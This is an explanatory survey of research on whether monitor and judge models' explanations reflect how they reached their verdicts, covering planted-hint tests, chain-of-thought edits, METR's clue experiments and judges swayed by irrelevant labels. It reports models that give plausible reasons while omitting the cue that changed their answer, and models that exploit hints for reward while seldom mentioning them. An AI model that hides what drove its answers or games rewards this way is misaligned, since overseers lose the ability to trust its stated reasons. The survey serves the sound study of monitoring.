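# Asking a monitor model to explain its verdict, and whether the explanation reflects how the verdict was reached

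## What a monitor model is and what people want from its explanations

A monitor model is a language model that assesses a piece of text, or a record of behaviour, and returns a verdict in the form of a label, a score or a ranking. Judge models grade or rank answers, and developers use them to compare systems and to reward good answers while training new ones. Guard models label requests and replies as safe or unsafe, usually as a filter around a chatbot. Users can ask a monitor model why it returned a verdict, and it will reply in fluent prose, but that prose may not describe what produced the verdict. Few researchers have tested whether it does on monitors directly, and much of the evidence comes from models doing other tasks, such as answering exam questions.

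At its simplest, a monitor is a function. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) defines a judge model as a map from an input x to one of K possible outcomes. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to grade medical and scientific answers. The judge model receives a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, which is a weighted list of things a good answer should do, and returns True or False. A program then combines the weighted verdicts into a single reward. Many judge models also explain their verdicts. Those in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) returned a verdict and an explanation but no probability, so the explanation was the only information they gave beyond the verdict.

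In an invented example, a pet owners' forum runs every post through a guard model, with a line of account data above the post. Under the forum's rules, the model must assess only the post. A member writes, "What is the quickest poison to kill a dog that barks all night?" The account line shows that other members have reported this person twice in the past month. The guard model returns "unsafe". When a moderator asks why, the model answers that the post is a request for help with poisoning an animal. The moderator finds this convincing, as most people would. She then deletes the account line and runs the model again on the same post, and it returns "safe".

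The account line is a cue, a detail that should not affect the verdict. The edited input is a counterfactual, a changed version that shows whether the verdict changes too. Here the verdict did change, and the explanation had not mentioned the cue.

### The two orders of generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the input and the tokens before it. A monitor's written reasons can therefore affect its verdict only if it writes them before the verdict.

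In the verdict-first order, the model draws a verdict y from p(y | x) and then a post-hoc explanation e from p(e | x, y). In the reasoning-first order, the model draws a chain of thought r from p(r | x) and then the verdict y from p(y | x, r). *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes the two orders similarly and conjectures that reasoning written first is more likely to reveal how the model decided.

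When the verdict y comes before the explanation e, e cannot cause y, because stopping the model right after the verdict would leave y the same. Chiang and Lee (2023) made this point in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, which tested ChatGPT as a grader of summaries and dialogue. When the prompt demanded only a number, ChatGPT's coherence ratings for news summaries correlated with human ratings at 0.344. When the prompt asked for a number followed by an explanation, the correlation rose to 0.557. The explanation cannot have caused the rise, but the request for one could have, because the request is part of x. Some of the gain appeared without a request for an explanation. A prompt that left the format open reached 0.46, although ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number. For the rest of the gain, Chiang and Lee suggest, but did not test, that asking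 for reasons pushes the model towards ratings that are easy to explain, which are often the ratings people give.

A post-hoc explanation can be true even if it played no part in producing the verdict, just as a log entry written after an event can be true. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that such explanations are often true. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no access to information about how the prediction came about. This is a reason for suspicion but not a proof, because in the transformer networks behind current language models, later tokens can draw on activations (the network's internal numerical states) from earlier positions. The design therefore allows an accurate report but does not ensure one.

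Writing the reasoning r before the verdict y allows r to affect y but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model still has access to the input x and may return the same verdict whatever r contains, in which case p(y | x, r) equals p(y | x) and the reasoning has no effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports models whose final answer could be read from their activations before the chain of thought began. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends putting the explanation first only as a way to make a faithful explanation more likely.

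There is some evidence that writing reasons first changes judge models' verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained before deciding with the same judges told to give only the verdict. On an easier set of questions, the verdicts generally became less consistent without the explanation. On a harder set, many weaker judges got much worse without it, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. The comparison does not show whether the particular reasons a judge writes affect its verdict.

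Zhang and colleagues tested judges that wrote their critique before the verdict and judges that wrote it after, and used a second model to check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. One would expect this of text written to fit an existing conclusion, so a high match between reasons and verdict is not evidence that the reasons produced the verdict. The verdict-first judges also had the best accuracy in five of the eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that writes a poor critique first may then anchor on it. If they are right, the critique r was a cause of the verdict y in those cases and made it less accurate.

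### Reasoning and rationalisation in earlier language research

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues drew the same distinction in *e-SNLI* (2018), where they trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one design, a network picked the label and then wrote an explanation for it. In the other, a first network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from that explanation alone. The explanation-first design was slightly less accurate on labels, at just under 82% compared with about 84%, but its explanations were better. When the team checked the first hundred test items by hand, they marked 35% of the label-first explanations correct, compared with 64% for the best explanation-first version.

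"Correct" here meant that the explanation gave a sound argument for the label, not that it accurately described how the network reached it. The second network never saw the original sentences, so its label had to come from the explanation, whereas today's monitors, even those that reason first, still have access to the input when they write the verdict. The first network in the 2018 design could still have chosen a label first and then written an explanation to fit it, since Camburu and colleagues found that a classifier could recover the label from an explanation alone about 97% of the time.

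In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) called explaining before predicting "reasoning" and predicting before explaining "rationalization". For reasoning, the prompt contained a question and its answer choices and ended with "commonsense says". For rationalization, it also contained the answer and ended with "because". They held that rationalizations could not count as commonsense reasoning, but thought such explanations still made the model more interpretable.

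In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adopted the same terms and measured how much an explanation helped an observer predict a model's output, correcting for explanations that simply give the answer away. The rationalizing models did better than the reasoning ones, the opposite of what one might expect. These were small models trained on human-written explanations, so the finding may not carry over to a modern guard model. It still shows that an explanation conditioned on the answer can be informative about behaviour.

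The word "rationalization" does not yet have a settled meaning. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) uses it neutrally for any natural-language justification of a model's output. In debates about monitors, it usually has its less flattering everyday sense of a convincing explanation that names reasons other than those that produced the verdict.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

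*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Both are also separate from whether the output was right. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which Camburu makes this point, that a good argument for the true answer is independent of how the model reached its own answer.

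In the forum case the verdict was correct, because the post did ask how to poison a dog. The explanation was plausible, and everything it said about the post was true. But it was a false, or at best badly incomplete, description of how the monitor reached its verdict, because the monitor judged the same post safe when the account line was removed.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. If a programmer on the same forum asks how to kill a child process, which means stopping a subprogram, the guard model might return "unsafe" and explain that the post talks of killing a child. If the verdict changes once someone rewords that phrase, the explanation is faithful. The verdict is still wrong, but the forum's engineers now know what to fix. Herrewijnen and colleagues note both possibilities and worry more about convincing but unfaithful explanations, since these can hide errors from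 the people who are supposed to catch them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real grounds. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

Researchers can easily measure one of these properties and report another. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses an evaluator to check whether a judge model's rationale names a specific, substantive difference between two answers, only in cases where the judge picked the right answer. This is a sensible test of whether the reason is good, but a judge could pass it every time with reasons that played no part in its choice. Asking people to rate explanations does not help either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand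 the model and would not need the explanation.

### What people want the explanation for

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists ethics, safety, accountability and scientific understanding as reasons for explaining a model, and describes accountability as perhaps the core one. People usually have a more specific reason for asking a monitor to explain its verdict, and how faithful the explanation needs to be depends on that reason.

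An auditor wants to know whether the monitor relies on grounds it should not use, which requires a faithful explanation or some other evidence. A rationale may mention a cue that had no effect on the verdict, so a mention alone does not prove influence. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counts words about sources and citations in judge models' rationales to see whether a display of references sways the judges, but it treats the counts as supporting evidence, not causal proof.

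Debugging also needs faithful explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, observe that an unfaithful explanation of an error misdirects the developer. An engineer who believed the explanation from the forum's guard model would adjust how the model handles animal cruelty and leave the account line in place.

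For appeals, the law sometimes requires a faithful explanation. When a lender in the United States rejects an applicant, the official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues attribute this partly to efforts to prevent discrimination, since lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to use forbidden ones. That deterrent fails if lenders can give a harmless reason instead of the real one. People who appeal also need to know what would change the decision, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows that a true reason may not tell them.

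Human review is the least clear-cut case. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people who make the final decision should treat a model's explanation as an argument to weigh, however it was produced. The moderator can reread the post, see that it does ask about poisoning a dog, and remove it. Her decision is sound even though the explanation was unfaithful. But the same paper states that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both claims seem right, but for different kinds of reviewer. A reviewer who checks the explanation against the post only needs it to point to the relevant content. One who accepts the verdict because the reasons sound sensible is relying on them to describe how the monitor reached it.

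An explanation's usefulness to a reviewer is also poor evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model relied on.

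### Tests of faithfulness, and why they disagree

Researchers have four main ways to test an explanation. They can plant a cue in the input and, when it changes the answer, check whether the explanation mentions it. They can cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it, and see whether the answer changes, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. They can ask an observer to predict the model's behaviour on a related question with and without the explanation, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Or they can examine the model's internal activations, often with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read information from them.

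The moderator's deletion of the account line is the same kind of test as the planted cues, and it is weak evidence on its own. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can give different outputs to an identical input, and that removing a comma can change a prediction. She would need to run both versions many times and try some trivial edits for comparison before attributing a change in the verdict to the account line.

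Different criteria of faithfulness can give different results even on the same data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases in which question-answering models had changed an answer to match a misleading hint, and compared three ways of judging whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases classed 74.4% of the cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to examine what the search had missed raised the share to 82.6%. A separate judge model, which looked for signs that the hint had served as a reason, gave 69.7%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and the separate judge 53.9%. One model ranked first of twelve by the panel method and seventh by the separate judge.

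Young's explanation is that one method measures mention of the hint and the other measures dependence on it. If the forum's guard model had written "the sender has prior reports, but the post alone breaks the rules", it would have mentioned the cue while denying that the cue mattered.

Tests that edit the reasoning agree no better with an outside standard. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared them with its own faithfulness labels on a set of logic questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, the test that inserts mistakes scored between 6 and 30 across four models, and the test that cuts the reasoning short scored below 0 for two of them. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found that two metrics for free-text explanations could disagree substantially about which explanations were faithful.

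Shanklin and colleagues show that such conflicts can arise even when measurement is careful. They study explanations that pick out parts of the input or give each part an importance score, and they prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Let s be the model's score for its verdict. To measure sufficiency, we keep only the parts that the explanation names and see how far s falls; a small fall is good. To measure comprehensiveness, we delete those parts instead, and a large fall is good. Some invented scores for the forum post, where a score above 0.70 gives the verdict "unsafe", show how the two criteria can disagree.

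| What the guard model receives | Score for "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| The post and the account line | 0.90 |
| Only the word "poison" | 0.60 |
| Only the account line | 0.30 |
| Everything except the word "poison" | 0.80 |
| Everything except the account line | 0.65 |

"Poison" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.30 when the monitor sees only that word and by 0.60 when it sees only the account line. The account line is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.25, while removing "poison" lowers it by 0.10. Both calculations are right, since sufficiency measures the effect of a piece of text by itself and comprehensiveness measures what it adds to the rest.

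Jacovi and Goldberg respond to the general difficulty by dropping the yes-or-no standard for faithfulness. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Shanklin and colleagues add that the explanation's claim must be specified first. "Because of the word poison" might mean that the word was enough for the verdict, or that the verdict would have changed without it. Which claim to test depends only on how someone will use the explanation.

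They use loan refusals as an example. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either of the two joint factors would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Testing one change at a time doesn't always solve this, because some penalties apply when either of two faults is present. If both are present, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged, so the test doesn't identify either as a cause.

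## Questions with planted hints: chains of thought that leave out the cause of the answer

The planted-hint test comes from research on models that answer exam questions, not research on monitors. Multiple-choice questions suit the test because the answer is a single letter, so a changed answer is easy to see.

### Biased prompts

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted biases in questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and gave them to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, the team reordered the options in the solved examples before the question so that the correct one always had the same letter. Other prompts attributed an answer to a supposed expert. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the models often chose the letter that was correct in the examples.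 When that letter was wrong, they wrote detailed reasoning for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, and the feature changed the answer without appearing in any of the chains of thought. As the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this rules out a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The chains may still have affected the answer, since the bias may have skewed the reasoning, which then led to the biased answer.

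### Edits to the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. Their main model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, which averaged four sentences.

In one test, the researchers cut each chain of thought off after every sentence in turn and asked the assistant for its answer at that point. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the assistant continued the reasoning from there. One algebra question, for instance, required the assistant to take 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

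For each test they computed a score, roughly the share of edited chains that changed the answer, averaged over the places where they made the edit. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer. The scores on four of the eight tasks show the range.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
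| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model nearly always gave the same answer regardless of changes to its reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often affected the answer but barely improved accuracy, so the gain in accuracy doesn't reliably show whether reasoning affects the answer.

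Two further edits tested whether the chain helped in ways other than through its stated reasoning. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. When they had a model reword the chain, accuracy stayed about the same, so it is unlikely that the phrasing carried hidden information. The result with dots may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models gained from meaningless filler, particularly after training designed for it.

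Model size also affected how much answers depended on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers depended less on the reasoning for larger models and for easier sums. This is probably because a model that can already answer a question has little need for written steps.

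These tests detect reasoning that has no effect on the answer, but not causes that the reasoning leaves out, which Turpin and colleagues looked for. A chain of thought on an algebra problem could pass every test and still omit a hint that had changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning, and they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

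### Hints in reasoning models

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used questions from MMLU, an exam set covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

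They used six kinds of hint. A prompt could say that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or that the model itself had chosen it earlier. It could mark the option with a visual pattern, list it in the question's metadata, or include a piece of grading code that accepted only that option. The last kind gave the answer along with a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. The procedure had four steps:

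1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Count the hint as used only if the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. For those cases, have a judge model read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The admission rate is the share of cases from step 3 that pass step 4. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length and apparent care are not evidence that it is complete.

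Chen and colleagues also tested whether training changed how often models admitted using a hint. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct outcomes raised the rate a little, and then the gains levelled off. In other runs, models learned to exploit hints to earn reward, but they mentioned the hints in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

### An admission rate, worked through

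Young repeated the test in early 2026 on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, and the second prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint counts as used. If it stays with C or moves to D, the case is excluded. A chain of thought that reads "the professor is an expert in this, so B is probably right" counts as admitting the hint's influence, while one that supports B with chemistry alone does not.

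The answer moved to the hinted option in about a third of the runs with a written hint, which gives the 10,276 cases described earlier. (Young left the visual pattern out of this count.) The judge model that looked for dependence on the hint gave these results for each kind:

| Hint | Hint used | Hint admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 231 | 35.5% |
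| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 1,097 | 53.9% |
| Metadata with an answer key | 1,531 | 1,070 | 69.9% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 2,829 | 2,198 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 2,565 | 79.4% |
| All hints | 10,276 | 7,161 | 69.7% |

The overall admission rate is 7,161 ÷ 10,276, or 69.7%. It depends heavily on the mix of hints. The last two kinds, which both suggest cheating, make up 59% of the cases and have the highest admission rates. The unweighted average of the five rates is 63.3%, and the rate for the professor hint alone is 53.9%.

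The rate also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Comparing whole models, Young found no consistent link between chain length and admission. This does not contradict the earlier finding, which was about individual chains.

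The higher numbers are not evidence of progress since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in this one. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the version of the model available may have changed, and the new judge used a broader definition of an admission. Even small changes in wording can matter. Anthropic had found an admission rate of 60% for hints from a supposed expert and 0% for hints in grading code, and the evaluation organisation METR later found that such results were sensitive to how the prompt presented the hint.

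Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, the text that a user normally reads. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of chains and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged while reasoning. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the chain contains. Either way, someone who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

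*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places the cue in the reasoning itself. The inserted sentences tell the model to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and give either a mild or an openly hateful reason. As the title indicates, the inserted text changes what the models write, but the models don't disclose this.

### Switches that the hint did not cause

A model can change its answer by chance, in which case its chain of thought should not mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) shows how often this can happen. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 GPQA questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the correct option, step 3 would have counted all 16 as hint use.

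Chen and colleagues corrected for chance by assuming that random switches land equally often on every option. In an invented example of such a correction, a model answering 1,000 four-option questions switches to the hinted option 100 times and to the other two options 40 times in total. Chance therefore produces about 20 switches per option, so about 80 of the 100 switches to the hinted option are due to the hint. If 24 of those 100 chains of thought mention the hint, the raw admission rate is 24% and the corrected rate is 24 ÷ 80, or 30%.

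METR objects that random switches are not spread evenly across the options. A model that has ruled out two options will guess between the other two. If the hint points to the correct answer, a second attempt that isn't influenced by the hint is also more likely to give that answer than any other. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong option, which makes this less of a problem, but Young's formula doesn't correct for chance and relies on a single run without the hint. Some of the chains counted as omitting the hint therefore probably come from runs where the answer changed by chance.

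### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so a chain of thought that describes it in a few sentences will leave out some causes even if everything in the text is true.

They first ran the usual test on three fairly small models and got the usual result. The chains omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the same chains. In many settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and for one model and hint it did so 60% of the time. Another test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at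 least half of the chains that this test could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

Their next argument uses repeated sampling. If a chain leaves out the hint only for lack of space, another attempt may include it. Let n be the number of sampled chains that end in the hinted answer and c the number of those that mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k chains drawn from the n mentions it is

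1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For hints from a professor, this chance came close to 0.9 for one model with 16 chains, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For metadata and visual marks it hardly rose at all.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, but the formula produces a rise whenever c is above zero. If 4 of 20 chains mention the hint, the chance of seeing at least one mention is 20% when one chain is sampled and 62% when four are, even though no chain has become more complete. The two authors reply that the flat curves for the other hints are evidence against random luck, but a mention rate close to zero would also give a flat curve. A moderator who asks a monitor for one explanation gets only one sample, so the higher chance from sampling several does not apply.

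Their best evidence is about how the hint acts. They measured the probability of the hinted answer while changing the hint and the chain of thought separately. As an invented example, suppose this probability is 0.10 with no hint and the original chain. If adding the hint and keeping that chain raises it to 0.35, the hint's direct effect is 0.25. If leaving out the hint but using the chain the model wrote after seeing it gives 0.40, the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, is 0.30. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on every task, although none of the chains in this test mentioned the hint. For the metadata hint, which gives the answer away directly, the direct effect was generally larger.

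So a chain that omits the hint may still help produce the answer, because it contains arguments that the hint prompted. A reader would mistake those arguments for the model's independent reasons. This is somewhat reassuring to someone who wants to know whether the written steps affected the answer, but it does not help an auditor find out whether a monitor relied on a forbidden cue, because the chain still omits the cue.

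Errors by the judge model that looked for mentions of the hint affect these results. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

### Clues that need written reasoning

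The main reply to the hint studies comes from METR, which suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a report. A model doesn't need to write down a hint that it can use instantly, but if working out what the hint means takes several steps, the model will probably write those steps in its chain of thought.

To test this, METR replaced multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers. It kept only problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer was almost certainly due to the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser inside an email exchange. METR measured each clue's difficulty by showing it to the model and demanding an immediate answer with no reasoning. A clue counted as trivial if the model answered correctly at least 99% of the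 time, and as requiring a chain of thought if the model answered correctly at most 1% of the time. The three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This count uses a relaxed standard. If the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a chain of thought passes when it works out 16 and then 23, even if it gives a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. Models often failed the strict standard, which requires them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clues were complex.

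METR also had a monitor, OpenAI's o3, read each chain without seeing the prompt and judge whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clue use, including about 99% of those with trivial clues, and cleared 96.2% of the runs without clue use. The task may have been easy, because a chain that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks odd. METR acknowledges that the runs with and without clue use came from different kinds of prompt, which could also have helped the monitor. METR had also firmly instructed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

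The experiment shows that a monitor can get a lot of information from another model's chain of thought, but METR did not test whether o3's explanations of its own verdicts were faithful.

### The argument that chains of thought are not explanations

Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring. Their claim is that a chain on its own, without further checks, does not explain why a model gave an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful chain:

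- Each step must matter to the answer.
- The answer must depend on the reasoning.
- The chain must include every critical cause.
- The reasoning must follow proper standards, such as those of logic.

One example uses a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. A model reasons correctly until the last step, then copies a planted line that gives the sum of the sides as 32 instead of 30. The model's answer of 32 comes from that line, but it never mentions the line, so the answer appears to come from its reasoning.

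The fourth condition, soundness, is hard to defend because reasoning can be faithful without being good. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The argument holds without soundness, since a chain of thought that leaves out the cause of the answer already fails the third condition.

To see how other researchers use chains of thought, they also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. It classified 217 as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain reflects the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. The count depends on the classification, since an earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244.

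Barez and colleagues grant Zaman and Srivastava's point that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they hold that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Others object that people rationalise too, so the standard is too high for a machine. Barez and colleagues reply that courts and coworkers can check a person's account against other evidence, that people are not normally trained to hide their real thoughts, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations but nobody may inspect a person's mind that way. The second reason is doubtful, because officials and managers do learn which reasons sound acceptable. The first is more convincing, and it applies to any monitor whose users read the explanation and check nothing else.

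METR and Barez and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. METR asks whether a chain of thought contains enough information to catch a certain kind of behaviour, and Barez and colleagues ask whether it gives the causes of an answer. A chain can contain enough information to catch the behaviour without giving the causes of the answer, as with the numbers from a dream.

### Monitors and their cues

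A guard model's verdict is often one word about a short text, and a capable model can probably produce it without writing anything first. The task is therefore more like the school science questions, where edits to the reasoning hardly changed the answers, than like the algebra problems. METR's measure of difficulty would be easy to adapt to guard models. A tester would ask the model many times for the verdict alone and check whether it matches the verdict given after a chain of thought.

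Some monitoring does need written steps. A judge model that grades a long proof may have to work through it to find the error, and its chain of thought should then contain something about that error. But the difficulty of the clue is what mattered in METR's experiment, and most cues that could sway a judge model, such as an author's name, need no working out even when the grading does. METR's examples of simple behaviours that may leave no trace in a chain of thought include taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a résumé, which is the kind of evaluation a monitor does.

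METR's argument does not support trusting post-hoc explanations, since a monitor writes them after it has reached its verdict. Young's low figures for final answers are another reason for caution, although those models had not been asked to explain themselves.

The admission rates in these studies do not apply directly to monitors, because the hints give an answer outright, while a cue such as the account line on the pet owners' forum only makes one verdict more likely. More direct evidence now comes from studies that plant cues in the text judge models read, and from some guard models that reason before giving a verdict.

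The test also needs a different correction for chance when it is run on a guard model. With only two labels, there is no third option to show how often the verdict changes at random, so the only remedy is to repeat each input. Suppose the forum's guard model returns "unsafe" in 2 of 20 runs without the account line and in 14 of 20 with it. The account line then caused about 12 of those 14 verdicts. If all 14 explanations mention only the post, about 12 of them leave out a cause, though nobody can tell which 12.

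## Judge models shown irrelevant labels: verdicts move and explanations do not say why

An easy way to test a judge model that compares two answers for hidden influences is to label each answer, swap the labels and check whether the verdict follows them. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with two judge models and checked whether the judges' reasons mentioned the labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. These judges were working as monitors, unlike the models in the hint experiments, which answered exam questions.

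### How the experiment worked

The researchers took 100 pairs of texts from each of two public collections. ELI5 contains answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language, and LitBench contains short stories written to a prompt. Below each pair in the judge's prompt, the researchers added an invented label for each text, for instance that Response 1 "was written recently (in 2025)" and that Response 2 dated from 1950. Each judge assessed every pair twice, the second time with the labels swapped but the same texts in the same order.

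The later study used six kinds of label: the source of the text (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and level of education.

The judge had to return the number of the better response and then a brief reason. The number came first, so the reason is a post-hoc explanation, though the later paper sometimes calls it a chain of thought.

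Suppose a judge model compares two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. When the first answer is labelled 2025, the judge picks it and explains that it is clearer and more complete. When the labels are swapped, the judge picks the second answer and says the same about it. Neither text has changed, so the two explanations contradict each other, but someone who reads only one of them has no reason to doubt it.

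### Two definitions of a verdict shift

The main measure in *The Judge Who Never Admits* is the verdict shift rate. The text defines it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but the table captions define it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under the two labellings.

Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the judge picks whichever text has the favoured label in a pairs and whichever text has the other label in b pairs. The definition in the main text gives a + b, and the one in the captions gives a − b. The tables must use a − b, because some of their values are negative and a share of changed verdicts cannot be negative.

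*The Silent Judge* reports that on ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first response 72 times out of 100 when it was labelled as new and 42 times when it was labelled as old, a shift of 30 points. At least 30 verdicts must have changed, but as many as 86 could have, with 58 moving towards the newer label and 28 towards the older one.

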